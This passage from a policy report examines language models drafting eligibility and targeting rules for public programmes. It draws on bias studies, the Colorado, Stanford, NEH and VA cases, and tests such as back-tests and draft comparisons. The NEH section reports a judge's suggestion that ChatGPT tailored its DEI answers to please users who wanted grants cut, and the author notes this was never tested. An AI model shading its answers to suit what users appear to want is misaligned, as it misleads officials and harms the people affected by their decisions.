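The number in the request probably matters, because "five times as bad" has a definite meaning that researchers can compare with the model's decisions, unlike the "slight" focus in the ARMMAN commands. The triage study suggests that capable models can follow a trade-off that officials state as a number, though it tested individual decisions and not weights in a formula.

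### From individual decisions to drafted rules

A council that adopts a drafted rule avoids the instability seen in St. Louis, because one fixed formula scores every household. But the instability may return if the model's drafts differ. If one draft gives each child three points and another gives one, the council's choice of draft affects every large family in the district. Errors in thousands of separate comparisons partly cancel out, but a badly chosen weight hurts the same kind of household every time.

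Repeated drafts of a precise rule can be very consistent. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a guide to combining language models with written rules, describes a small test in which a model drafted a rule five times from one sentence of policy. All five final drafts passed the same six hidden test cases, three at the first attempt and two after the model corrected a syntax error.

Agreement was much lower on harder legal texts. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) asked nine leading models to turn each of ten EU legal provisions into a tree of conditions joined by words such as "and" and "or". They then used software to search for combinations of facts on which two trees gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, only about half were logically equivalent. Trees that shared most of their structure could still give different answers in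 many cases.

Some of these disagreements came from simple errors. Under EU consumer law, a contract term may be unfair if the customer had no chance to negotiate it. One model, Kimi K2.5, treated a term as not negotiated only if the supplier had written it in advance *and* could not prove that negotiation took place. Two other models accepted either condition, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct. In their example, Kimi's version would leave a gym member without protection against a clause the manager had made up on the spot. The clinic's choice between a product and a sum was likewise between requiring both conditions and accepting either.

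Other disagreements reflected real ambiguity. Eight models split evenly over whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that infers people's race from their faces for police use. The European Commission, in its guidelines, and civil society groups also differ over the wording that divided the models. A council that asked only one of these models would have received a definite answer and no sign that the question was open.

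The figure of one half counts two trees as different even if they disagree on only one combination of facts, which may hardly ever occur. The comparison also relied on another language model to match conditions across trees. Each model drafted each provision only once, so the study measures differences between models but not how much a single model's drafts vary between attempts. None of these tests had a model repeatedly choose weights for a priority as vague as "the most vulnerable families". Such a phrase leaves more open than a legal provision does, so drafts based on it could easily vary more, unless models tend to use the same conventional proxies.

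The triage study's method could also be adapted to a drafted rule whose cut-off was set by the model. If a survey shows that 25% of households scoring exactly at the cut-off are poor, the cut-off implies that missing a poor household is three times as bad as giving a grant to one that is not poor.

#### Bias between groups

Several studies have tested whether models write rules that favour particular groups. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes the usual test, which runs a model-written program on two people who are identical except for a protected characteristic, such as gender. The program counts as biased if the results differ. The study applies this test to seven demographic characteristics and records which group benefits.

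*FairCoder* (2025) had models write functions for hiring, college admissions and medical treatment. Most models' hiring functions favoured women over men and clearly favoured younger candidates over older ones. Several also favoured Black and Hispanic candidates. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) uses the same tasks to study newer models that reason before they write code. Its hiring prompts cover 540 occupations and include gender, race and age among the candidates' attributes. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that generated code consistently showed social biases, including by ethnicity, region, education and employment status.

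This definition of bias only partly suits targeting, because some of these characteristics are meant to count. A rule that gives extra points to people over 65 fails the test, even if the council asked for pensioners to come first. The test is more useful for characteristics that the priority statement leaves out, but a rule can pass it and still shift help from one group to another. For example, if a rule gives points for owning no land and never mentions sex, changing "male" to "female" on the form does not change the score, but the rule would favour women in a district where few women own land.

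## Cases in which a priority was mistranslated

In the American cases below, mistranslated priorities deprived people of medical cover, early vaccination or research money, or put contracts for veterans' services at risk. Enough evidence later became public to show where each translation went wrong. The cases cannot show how often priorities are mistranslated, because courts and reporters rarely investigate schemes that work.

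### Colorado's benefits software

In September 2004 Colorado launched a computer system to handle applications for all its public benefits, including Medicaid and food assistance. Legislators had already decided who qualified, so the programmers only had to turn existing rules into code, much as the Beeck Center later asked GPT-4o to do.

Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, described the results in 2008. By April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system, which produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and benefit calculations. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. In outline, the rule was:

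eligible = meets the legal conditions **and** income below a limit **and** assets below a limit

The programmers added the last two conditions. The error resembles Kimi K2.5's misreading of EU consumer law, where an extra "and" also narrowed a protection. Another incorrect rule made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars.

Appeals were an unreliable remedy. Citron argues that hearing officers tend to assume a computer is right, and that programmers change rules in ways that courts and elected officials cannot review. To contest a refusal, a patient would have had to know that the income limit did not exist.

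Miscoded rules were only part of the trouble. NCLEJ, a legal organisation involved in a 2004 lawsuit against Colorado, describes massive delays and lost benefits after the launch. Late that year the plaintiffs won an injunction that required the state to clear its backlog and set up an emergency process for people who had lost help. In 2008 the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million because of errors in processing food assistance, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). Miscoded rules cannot explain all of that sum, because county workers could have to go through 80 screens for a moderately complex application and copy data between them by hand, and they would have made mistakes even with perfect rules.

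Some of the problems have lasted two decades. According to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the CBMS* (2025), the system's programming still contributes to wrongful Medicaid terminations. After the pandemic, for example, many people lost coverage because the system did not register documents they had sent.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, the university's hospital group in California, had to choose which employees would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. It employed more than 1,300 residents and fellows, who are qualified doctors in further training, and many of them treated Covid patients. ProPublica reported that the list included only seven residents, although it included some doctors who were seeing patients remotely from home.

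A committee had written a formula to rank the staff, and MIT Technology Review published a description of it:

score = points for age + points for job + points from state guidelines

The highest possible score was 3.48. Points rose steadily with age, and people over 65 or under 25 got a bonus. Points for the job counted most and depended on how common Covid had been among employees with the same role and in the same department, and on the role's share of all the tests the hospital had carried out. The job points did not take into account whether a person treated Covid patients.

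Infections among colleagues were therefore a poor proxy for danger at work. The formula counted an infection an office worker caught at a family dinner the same as one a nurse caught on a ward. A ward full of Covid patients could also score low if its protective equipment worked well.

Residents were also at a disadvantage because they rotate between departments. A chief resident told colleagues in an email that residents had no assigned "location" to enter in the calculation. They therefore missed out on points for the departments where they worked, just as a household loses points when a clerk enters a blank as zero. Most were too old for the youth bonus and too young to get many points for their age.

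When residents protested, a hospital director told them that the algorithm clearly hadn't worked right, although it had applied the formula its designers chose. Stanford apologised and promised to revise the plan.

### Humanities grants and ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, pays for books, archives, exhibitions and teaching. Expert reviewers, agency staff and an advisory council review applications before the chair decides. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. The American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that the order did not define DEI.

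By 3 April the government had ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The association and other groups sued, and the case produced an unusually full record of how officials applied a vague priority. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Colleen McMahon (2026), the federal judge who decided the case, reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

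#### From an executive order to a list

NEH staff made the first attempt. They rated each grant awarded since January 2021, when Joe Biden became president, as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". They ended no grants at this stage.

On 12 March two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body Trump had created to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grants or the humanities. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted the results under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later said he did not use this list to choose which grants to terminate.

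Fox then turned to grants that the staff had rated N/A. He gave ChatGPT 1,162 short descriptions from a spreadsheet, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked it to answer yes or no and then explain, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

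Fox combined the "yes" answers with the grants that the staff had flagged to produce a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. The published figures allow a rough estimate of ChatGPT's share. About 1,500 grants were under review, and Fox submitted 1,162 of them to ChatGPT. If the staff had cleared all of those, they had flagged about 350 others, and ChatGPT would have added around 700, or 60% of the descriptions it received.

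#### What counted as DEI

McMahon quotes many of the explanations. These are shortened:

| Project | Why ChatGPT connected it with DEI |
|---|---|
| Stories about the Holocaust by Soviet Jewish writers | Explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust |
| Film on a massacre of Black Americans in 1873 | Covers an event that affected Black civil rights |
| Whaling museum's new pavilion | Creates an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
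| Edition of inscribed Roman laws | Contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| Digital copies of old Boston Pops concerts | Shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| University course in medical humanities | Improves the well-being of students preparing for health careers |

The explanations share no definition of DEI. In the first two rows, a project qualifies because it is about a minority. The whaling museum used the word "inclusive" in its description. The last three projects qualify for spreading knowledge or helping students, which most work in the humanities is supposed to do.

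The wording of the question made such answers likely. The phrase "at all" sets the lowest possible cut-off, so a passing connection counts as much as a project wholly devoted to diversity. The NEH staff had used a scale with several levels, but Fox's question allowed only yes or no. A 120-character limit also left little room to explain that a connection was weak.

McMahon suggests another cause, that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to end grants, and supplied them. This is possible, but the record contains no test of it, and if the estimate above is about right, ChatGPT also answered "no" to hundreds of descriptions. The wording and the missing definition could explain many of the odd answers even if ChatGPT was not trying to please its users.

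Some answers did match what Fox wanted. He testified that a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was properly classed as DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices. He also agreed that the film about the 1873 massacre was DEI because it focused on a single race. A clear definition might have removed the Roman laws from the list, but these films would have stayed on it if Fox had written the definition.

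#### Objections and cancellations

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, did not know that the reasons on the spreadsheet came from ChatGPT, but he could see that some made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that the projects his staff had rated N/A were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", and recommended sparing those whose stated reason showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. The letters went out under McDonald's name, which DOGE personnel had typed in.

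The classification affected the outcome less than its prominence in the case suggests. Fox and Cavanaugh also ended most of the roughly 400 remaining grants, which neither the staff nor ChatGPT had connected with DEI. Their final lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel and about 40 to keep, including those for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. If ChatGPT had answered "no" for the whaling museum, the museum would probably have lost its grant anyway because the project was approved under Biden.

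#### The ruling and the appeal

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Government lawyers had suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he read ChatGPT's reason and disagreed with it.

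Under the ruling, ending a grant because of its perceived viewpoint was unlawful even if ChatGPT had labeled the grant accurately. The priority also conflicted with the agency's founding law. Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give "particular regard" to underrepresented scholars and institutions. DOGE treated the same subjects as grounds for cancellation.

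McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations but did not require it to pay the money immediately. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August. ACLS, an association of scholarly societies and one of the plaintiffs, told grantees that the ruling remained binding during the appeal and urged them to apply for reinstatement.

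The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT. The question to ChatGPT and its answers became public only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Fox had kept the descriptions and answers in a spreadsheet, so the plaintiffs could check them line by line.

### Contracts for veterans' services

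DOGE also used a language model at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. In June 2025 ProPublica published an investigation based on the tool's code, the contracts it had flagged and an interview with Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote the tool. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that the department could supposedly do without them.

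Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and flag those several steps removed from it. The model also had to judge whether the department's own employees could easily do the work, but it had no information about those employees. It received only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so it could miss the pages that described the work. It also valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars.

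The harm is harder to establish than in the grants case. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since cancelled, but staff also reviewed contracts, so the tool may not have caused those cancellations. Lavingia said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply follow its output.

### Where the translations failed

Each project went wrong at a different point, and some of the errors would have been much easier to find than others.

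| Case | Main fault in the translation | A check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Programmers added conditions that were not in the law | Run cases with known correct answers, separately for each programme |
| Stanford | Poor proxies, and no department to enter for residents | Count the people selected in each type of job |
| Humanities grants | No definition of DEI, and the lowest possible cut-off | Read a sample of the explanations |
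| Veterans' contracts | Vague criteria and missing information | Compare the answers with contract and staffing records |

A back-test would have worked best at Stanford, because the hospital could have found the problem without measuring each employee's true risk. Running the formula on its staff list would have shown that only seven of more than 1,300 residents qualified.

An overall error rate could have hidden the error in Colorado's cancer rule. Suppose the state had rerun 100,000 old applications, including 100 from patients affected by that rule. Wrongly refusing all 100 would have raised the overall error rate by 0.1 percentage points. Breaking the results down by programme would have shown that all 100 patients were wrongly refused. The state would also have needed correct answers to compare with, since caseworkers could have misread the law in the old decisions too.

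Checking the question used on the humanities grants would have required hardly any data. If ChatGPT said yes to about 60% of the descriptions, a random sample of 20 would have contained about 12 grants that it connected with DEI and the staff did not. Some would have reflected real disagreement about what the term covers, as with the film about the massacre. Others would probably have looked as strange as the Roman laws example, and anyone who read them would have seen that the question needed rewriting. Fox could also have submitted the grants that the staff had rated high and checked whether ChatGPT gave stronger reasons for those.

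The grants case differs from most targeting because DOGE was withdrawing money from scholars and institutions, not ranking people in need, and it wanted to end nearly everything. A council that wants its food grants to reach poor families, by contrast, has a reason to correct a rule that misses them. The case is also closer to asking a model to judge applicants' files than to asking it to draft a rule, because ChatGPT interpreted DEI afresh for each description. Neither this case nor the others involved a language model choosing the weights for a scoring rule, so they show how a vague instruction can go wrong but not how well rules drafted by a model perform in use.

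A test also has no effect if the people in charge ignore the result. Before most of the letters went out, McDonald had told Fox that some of the reasons did not support cancellation. Fox and Cavanaugh had his objection in writing but went ahead.

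## Checks before and after a drafted rule is used

An agency that takes objections seriously still needs to know which tests to run. Most of the tests are inexpensive, but few people have tried them on rules drafted by language models, so much of the evidence comes from rules written by people.

| Check | Error it can catch | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for its assumptions | Undefined words in the priority statement | Recommended for medical triage |
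| State the cost ratio and protected groups | Trade-offs nobody chose | Triage decisions, simulated health calls |
| Compare several drafts | Places that depend on the drafting | Simulated health calls, EU legal provisions |
| Back-test, with errors by group | Weak proxies, miscoded facts, neglected groups | PMTs and poverty scorecards |
| Read back or elicit priorities | Weights that officials would reject | A Mexican cash transfer |
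| Recheck rejected applicants | Wrongful refusals | American food assistance |
| Hear appeals | Wrong facts about a household | Many benefit schemes |
| Update answers and weights | Outdated information | PMTs |
| Draw lots near the cut-off | Arbitrary choices between near-equals | Proposed for risk scores |

### Questions before the draft

A useful list of assumptions would cover the choices that "help the most vulnerable families first" leaves open, such as whether a widower living alone counts as a family. Asking for the list takes minutes. When nobody has specified the trade-off, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* recommends that a system either ask for clarification or apply a cautious default and state it openly. The study did not test whether asking for clarification leads to better decisions.

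The list of assumptions and the formula can also disagree. In the ARMMAN simulations, a formula meant to favor young mothers rewarded a level of schooling instead, and a correct list would not have revealed the error. Someone has to match every number in the formula to a line in the list and question any number that has no match.

Officials can then state a cost ratio, which capable models followed fairly well in the triage study. The same study describes a method that does not depend on the model following instructions. Officials review a sample of cases, decide who was really in need, and pick the cut-off with the lowest total cost:

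total cost = (cost ratio × people in need left out) + people served who were not in need

Suppose caseworkers visit 100 applicants and the council sets the ratio at 5.

| Cut-off | In need but left out | Served but not in need | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 8 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 points | 4 | 25 | 45 |
| 4 points | 3 | 40 | 55 |

The council should choose five points, or six if the ratio is 2. The method works even when a model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as its scores rank people in roughly the right order. The researchers chose and scored their cut-offs on the same triage cases, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results with new patients. If a council has exactly 200 grants, that number already determines the cut-off.

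Naming protected groups in the prompt does little by itself to protect them. Verma and colleagues found that asking a model to limit side effects made little difference, while an external selector that measured side effects reduced them sharply. The main reason to name the groups is to have someone measure how the rule affects them.

### Comparing drafts

The council should ask for several drafts, preferably from different models. Suppose two drafts each select 200 of the 1,000 households and have 130 in common. That is well above the 40 that two random lists would share on average. But each draft still selects 70 households that the other leaves out, so 35% of the places, and the outcome for 140 households, depend on which draft the council adopts.

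Error rates can hide this completely. Suppose a back-test gives these results:

| | Households | Of which poor |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 130 | 85 |
| Only on list A | 70 | 25 |
| Only on list B | 70 | 25 |
| On neither list | 730 | 65 |

Each draft reaches 110 of the 200 poor households, so both have an exclusion error of 45%. But 25 poor households get a grant only under draft A, and 25 others get one only under draft B.

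More information would help most with the households that are on only one list. About 36% of them are poor, compared with 65% of those on both lists and 9% of those on neither. If the council can afford some home visits, it could sensibly start with these 140 households. Kidd and colleagues estimate that a surveyor with a short form can visit about eight households a day, so one person would need 18 days to visit them all. Measuring consumption would take longer.

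The council should also find out which number causes the disagreement. If it is the number of points for each child, councillors can settle that themselves.

Agreement between drafts is weak evidence that a rule is sound. In the tests of written rules, one model made the same seven mistakes ten times, and drafts from a single model may all use the same conventional proxies. When drafts do differ, as in Verma and colleagues' simulations, officials can discard any draft that is worse than another for every group named in the priority statement. Choosing among the rest requires a value judgement.

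### Running a back-test

A back-test needs a survey that measured consumption and asked the questions on the council's registration form. The council could run it as follows:

1. Define "poor" before seeing any results.
2. Divide the surveyed households at random and put half of them aside.
3. Apply the draft to the other half exactly as staff would, with the same tie-break and treatment of blanks, and select the share of households that the programme can serve.
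4. Correct any faults, then run the final version once on the households put aside.
5. Compare both errors with those of a lottery, the current rule and a newly fitted PMT.

The second step matters because officials who adjust the points after each test gradually fit the rule to the survey used in the tests. The rule's results on that survey then increasingly overstate its accuracy, as a PMT's results do when it is tested on the survey that supplied its weights.

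The results should include both errors for each group. Suppose 140 of the 200 poor households have children and 60 do not. A rule that misses 42 of the first group and 48 of the second has an overall exclusion error of 45%, but it misses 30% of poor households with children and 80% of those without. The designers of the Poverty Probability Index, a set of short scorecards for 60 countries, similarly checked accuracy by region as well as nationally, according to *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* (2017).

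Such a check can show less about small groups. If the survey includes only 20 poor widows and the rule misses nine of them, the true exclusion error for widows could be from about a quarter to two-thirds. The council may have to combine several surveys or interview more widows before it can tell whether the rule treats them differently.

If a suitable survey already exists, the exercise takes little more than an analyst's time. It can expose a wrong index, a useless proxy or a harmful policy on blank entries. It cannot find households that never registered, and applicants who want a grant may answer differently from survey respondents.

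### Reading priorities back from a rule

Dividing one point value by another shows some of a point system's priorities. If a thatched roof earns four points and each child under five earns one, the roof counts as much as four small children, and a councillor can say whether that is reasonable. The survey can also be used to compare the ranks of households with equal consumption. The Indonesian researchers used this comparison to find that neighbours ranked widows as poorer than their spending suggested.

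Neither calculation separates a group's gains from the value the rule places on them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, an earlier version of their study of PROGRESA, separate the two in two steps. They first use a randomised trial to estimate how much each kind of household gains from the programme. They then search for the values that best reproduce the actual ranking, on the assumption that

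priority = welfare weight × (gain in consumption + value of gains in health and schooling + fixed value of taking part).

PROGRESA's formula gave indigenous households 47% more priority than otherwise similar households. But indigenous households also gained more from the program, and after adjusting for this, the implied weight on their welfare was about 12% lower than on other households' welfare. The implied weight was also about 6% higher for each additional household member and 33% lower if the head of the household had finished high school, though the last estimate is imprecise.

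Few agencies have the data for this. Mexico had it because it had introduced PROGRESA in 320 randomly chosen villages first and in 186 others later, and had surveyed households in both groups whether or not the formula would select them. Even with 6,642 households in the analysis, the best estimate for health was so uncertain that it implied a positive value for a child's sick day.

The results also depend on what the analyst includes. The method assigns no value to outcomes the analyst leaves out. If officials favour one race and the analysis omits race, the preference may appear as a weight on income. Officials may also have been wrong about who would gain, so the implied weights are not necessarily the ones they intended.

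### Choosing between concrete cases

Most councillors could choose between two households, even though few could say how many points widowhood deserves. One method, a multiple price list, changes one amount until the person's choice switches. Suppose a councillor would help a widow living on $60 a month before a couple living on $60 each. The questioner lowers the couple's amount to $55 each, then $50, then $45, when the councillor chooses the couple instead. For this councillor, being a widow counts about as much as having 25% less to live on.

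Björkegren and colleagues used such lists in a 2021 survey of 315 Mexican residents. The weights residents gave to different kinds of households were mostly similar to those implied by PROGRESA's formula, and only the difference for the age of the household head was statistically significant. But residents valued children's health much more highly than the formula implied. They considered sparing a young child a day's illness to be worth about 34% of a day's consumption, while the formula was consistent with at most 2%. Both figures are imprecise, but the gap between them is large enough to take seriously.

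Officials can also be asked to choose between pairs of hypothetical households. Johnston and colleagues describe work by Vayanos and others on an algorithm that learns policymakers' preferences between efficiency and fairness in housing. A council could make a set of these choices in an afternoon and keep some pairs back to test the draft rule. If the rule often ranks the household that most councillors rejected above the one they chose, its weights need another look. The choices are still hypothetical, though, and councillors may choose differently when a description mentions a widow's grandchildren.

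### Do reviewers notice a flawed rule?

Advice on using models for benefits usually includes human review, which the Beeck Center considers essential. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that rely on such oversight in some form and argues that the evidence mostly contradicts them. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically made decisions worse by doing so. Green notes, however, that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

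The closest test for benefits work is an experiment by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*. They gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers on the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers:

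| | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 75% | 54% | 22% |
| Correct suggestion | 85% | 79% | 68% |
| Wrong suggestion | 30% | 22% | 13% |

The chatbot's suggestions helped caseworkers overall because most were correct. But wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which caseworkers could usually answer without help. Caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (correlation of 0.04), and they followed its suggestions about as often when its accuracy was low as when it was high.

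Someone reviewing a scoring rule would have more time than these caseworkers, who spent about 40 seconds on a typical question and were told not to look anything up. But every question in the experiment had a correct answer in the regulations. If a draft gives a thatched roof too many points, the reviewer has no regulation to check it against. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust approval by a reader who has seen only the rule, but it does not measure how often reviewers miss a bad weight.

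A council could test its own reviewers by planting faults in a few drafts, such as a swapped age group or blanks counted as zero, and recording how many they find. It could also show them the rule's outcomes alongside its code. The acting head of the humanities agency spotted some of ChatGPT's strange classifications because he could read a reason beside each grant. But showing people the results does not guarantee many corrections. When Mexican officials presented PROGRESA's lists at community meetings, few households changed status. The lists may have been good, or residents may have seen little point in objecting.

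### Checking the people who were turned down

Once a rule is in use, the agency hears mostly from people who receive the service. The US food assistance program, SNAP, has a separate error rate for cases where a state refused, ended or suspended benefits. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, 44.5% of these cases contained an error in the 2023 fiscal year. That figure includes the 17% of cases where the decision was wrong, as well as cases with late, missing or unclear notices or faulty procedures.

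The overall rate was 43.8% in 2024, and the state figures in USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* include 18.4% for Idaho and 82.3% for Georgia. The definition does not support the reading by FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger organisation, that any rate above 50% means a state wrongfully refused or ended benefits in more than half of cases. FRAC is right, however, that the measure misses some exclusion, because a state counts a refusal as correct when the applicant could not reach a caseworker for the required interview.

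From 2027, states will pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs, depending on how often they pay recipients the wrong amount. FRAC points out that a state that refused everyone would have a perfect payment record. A council that checks only its 200 recipients gives its staff a similar incentive, because they can reduce the measured errors by being stricter.

The American reviews compare decisions with detailed regulations, but to find out whether a scoring rule misses poor people, the council would have to measure need among the households it rejected. Suppose 90 of its 800 rejected households are poor, and it visits 100 of the 800, chosen at random. It should find about 11 poor households. If it already knows that 110 recipients are poor, it can estimate that the exclusion error is between about 29% and 55%. A sample of this size can reveal a severe failure, but it is too small for choosing between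 two similar drafts.

Repeat visits can also catch bad data. Kidd and colleagues report that surveyors in Indonesia filled in 14.7% of the entries on a 2011 scorecard incorrectly. In Cambodia, independent surveyors revisited households and gave over 90% of them a lower poverty score than local surveyors had.

### Who appeals?

It is hard to find good data on how many wrongly excluded people appeal, but the Indonesian trial allows a rough estimate. Its error rates imply that the PMT left out about ten poor households in an average neighbourhood of 54, yet complaint boxes received only 1.7 complaints per neighbourhood. Even if each complaint came from a different one of those households, five in six did not complain. Community selection left out about as many poor households but drew only 0.6 complaints per neighbourhood, so complaint counts are not a reliable measure of errors. More people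 might complain about losing a monthly grant than about missing the trial's single $3 payment.

Green argues that review on request puts the burden on people a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. An agency could check this by comparing people who appeal with a random sample of rejected applicants. If the poorest or least educated rarely appeal, correcting only appealed cases will help better-off or better-educated applicants first.

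Appeals correct wrong facts much better than they correct a bad formula. A second visit changes the score if a clerk recorded a thatched roof as tin, but not if the form was right and the formula scored a destitute family as too well off. Kidd and colleagues give the example of the Philippines, where very poor families who appealed against their proxy means test result could only ask for another survey.

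They add that in many schemes, letting people appeal on grounds of poverty would make over half of the target group eligible to appeal, turning the process into a second round of applications. That is a serious drawback, but the council could still run a smaller version by keeping 20 of its 200 grants for a panel that considers facts outside the formula, such as a failed harvest. Without this reserve, every successful appeal would require more money or taking a grant from someone else.

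### New answers and new weights

Aiken and colleagues estimated how quickly a PMT goes out of date, using surveys from four African countries over ten years. With current data, the inclusion and exclusion errors averaged 42.4%. They rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. About three-quarters of the increase came from households' outdated answers and one-quarter from outdated weights. In a six-country version of the study, they found a similar increase of 1.5 to 1.9 points a year.

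After four years, then, the error would be about 49%. New weights would remove less than two percentage points of the increase, and new answers would remove about five. A council that asks a model for new weights every year but keeps the old answers in its register would correct only the smaller source of the increase.

Other methods lose accuracy at different speeds. In Burkina Faso, Hillebrecht and colleagues found that the PMT fell behind community selection after only a year. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) attributes this partly to communities giving weight to characteristics that better predicted future poverty. It proposes combining each new survey with earlier estimates instead of discarding them. Models based on phone data may lose accuracy even faster. In *Model Decay CDR Wealth Prediction in Haiti* (2024), a model was 15% to 30% less predictive than one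 trained on data two years newer.

Aiken and colleagues weighed survey costs against misdirected benefits and recommend updating both the register and the weights every one to three years. Governments typically wait five to eight years. Surveys are expensive (Indonesia's 2015 survey cost $100 million), and repeating them teaches people which answers qualify them for benefits. An official in northern Kenya told researchers that after honest households lost out in the first round, "everyone will become dishonest" in the second.

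Replacing a drafted formula can take grants away from families whose circumstances have not changed. If last year's formula and this year's each select 200 households, and only 130 are selected by both, 70 families lose their grants. The council should therefore adjust the existing rule unless a back-test shows that a new one is clearly better.

### Drawing lots near the cut-off

A lottery stops small, unreliable differences in score from deciding who gets a grant, although it does not make the rule more accurate. The council could give grants to the 130 households on both lists and draw lots among the 140 disputed ones for the remaining 70. On average, 25 of the winners would be poor, bringing the total to 110 poor households, the same as under either draft. Each disputed household would have an even chance of a grant, rather than depending on which draft the council adopted.

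Accuracy would suffer if the score still separated richer from poorer households within the group. The council can check this with its back-test and make the group smaller if necessary.

The lottery would also help show what the grant achieved, because winners and losers would differ only by chance and could be compared a year later. With 70 households in each group, the comparison would detect only a large effect, and the result would apply only to borderline cases. Pooling results from several districts or years could begin to provide the estimates of gain that Björkegren and colleagues' method requires.

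It is uncertain whether rejected households would accept a draw. Kidd and colleagues cite a man in Pakistan who told researchers that people there treated PMT selection as "luck". But only 17% of non-recipients in that programme considered its selection accurate and fair, compared with 58% of recipients. An open draw would at least let people see which part of the selection was left to chance.

### When councillors disagree

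Suppose draft A favours pensioners, draft B favours large families, and both pass every test. The council could still use a back-test to choose between them if it defined need as low consumption, but a councillor who wants pensioners first may reject that definition because old people cannot easily earn more. Visits to rejected households would rely on the same definition, and an appeals panel would need it to decide whether a family had been unlucky or had a weaker claim.

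Asking councillors to choose between cases shows more precisely where they disagree. If one treats widowhood as equal to 25% less consumption and another gives it no weight, the council could take the average, the median or a vote. These methods may produce different lists, and none of them proves either councillor wrong. The Los Angeles policymakers also had concrete alternatives in front of them and did not agree on a design.

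Björkegren and colleagues calculated how PROGRESA would have ranked households under the preferences in their survey. Indigenous households would have kept some priority, but less than the programme gave them. The preferences of 315 survey respondents are no reason to stop believing that Mexico owes those households redress for past injustice.

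## Who answers for the allocation

Suppose the council adopts a drafted rule without testing it, and the rule leaves out 80% of poor households without children. A year later, a caseworker realises that she keeps turning away hungry pensioners. At least six people or organisations contributed to the rule, and each can blame another.

| | Could they have known? | Could they have prevented it? | Can they repair it? |
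|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors who stated the priority | Only if someone showed them the results | Yes, by defining "vulnerable" | Yes, by changing the priority or the budget |
| Council, as the agency that adopted the rule | Yes, with a back-test | Yes, by rejecting the draft | Yes |
| Official who wrote the prompt | Partly, by reading the formula | Partly, by asking for several drafts | Only by proposing a new rule |
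| Vendor of the drafting software | Only with the council's data | Partly, by building in tests | In the software, but not in the list of recipients |
| Developer of the language model | Not for this district | Partly, by training the model to ask about trade-offs | Only in later drafts |
| Caseworker | Yes, but one family at a time | No | Only in single cases, if the council allows exceptions |

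The caseworker sees the harm first but cannot change the rule's weights. The developer never sees the register, but by running thousands of invented priority statements through its model, it could discover that the model favours children in nearly every draft, a pattern no single council would notice. If the councillors left their wording vague on purpose, any later complaint that the rule departed from their intentions is weaker.

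### Why the main duty belongs to the agency

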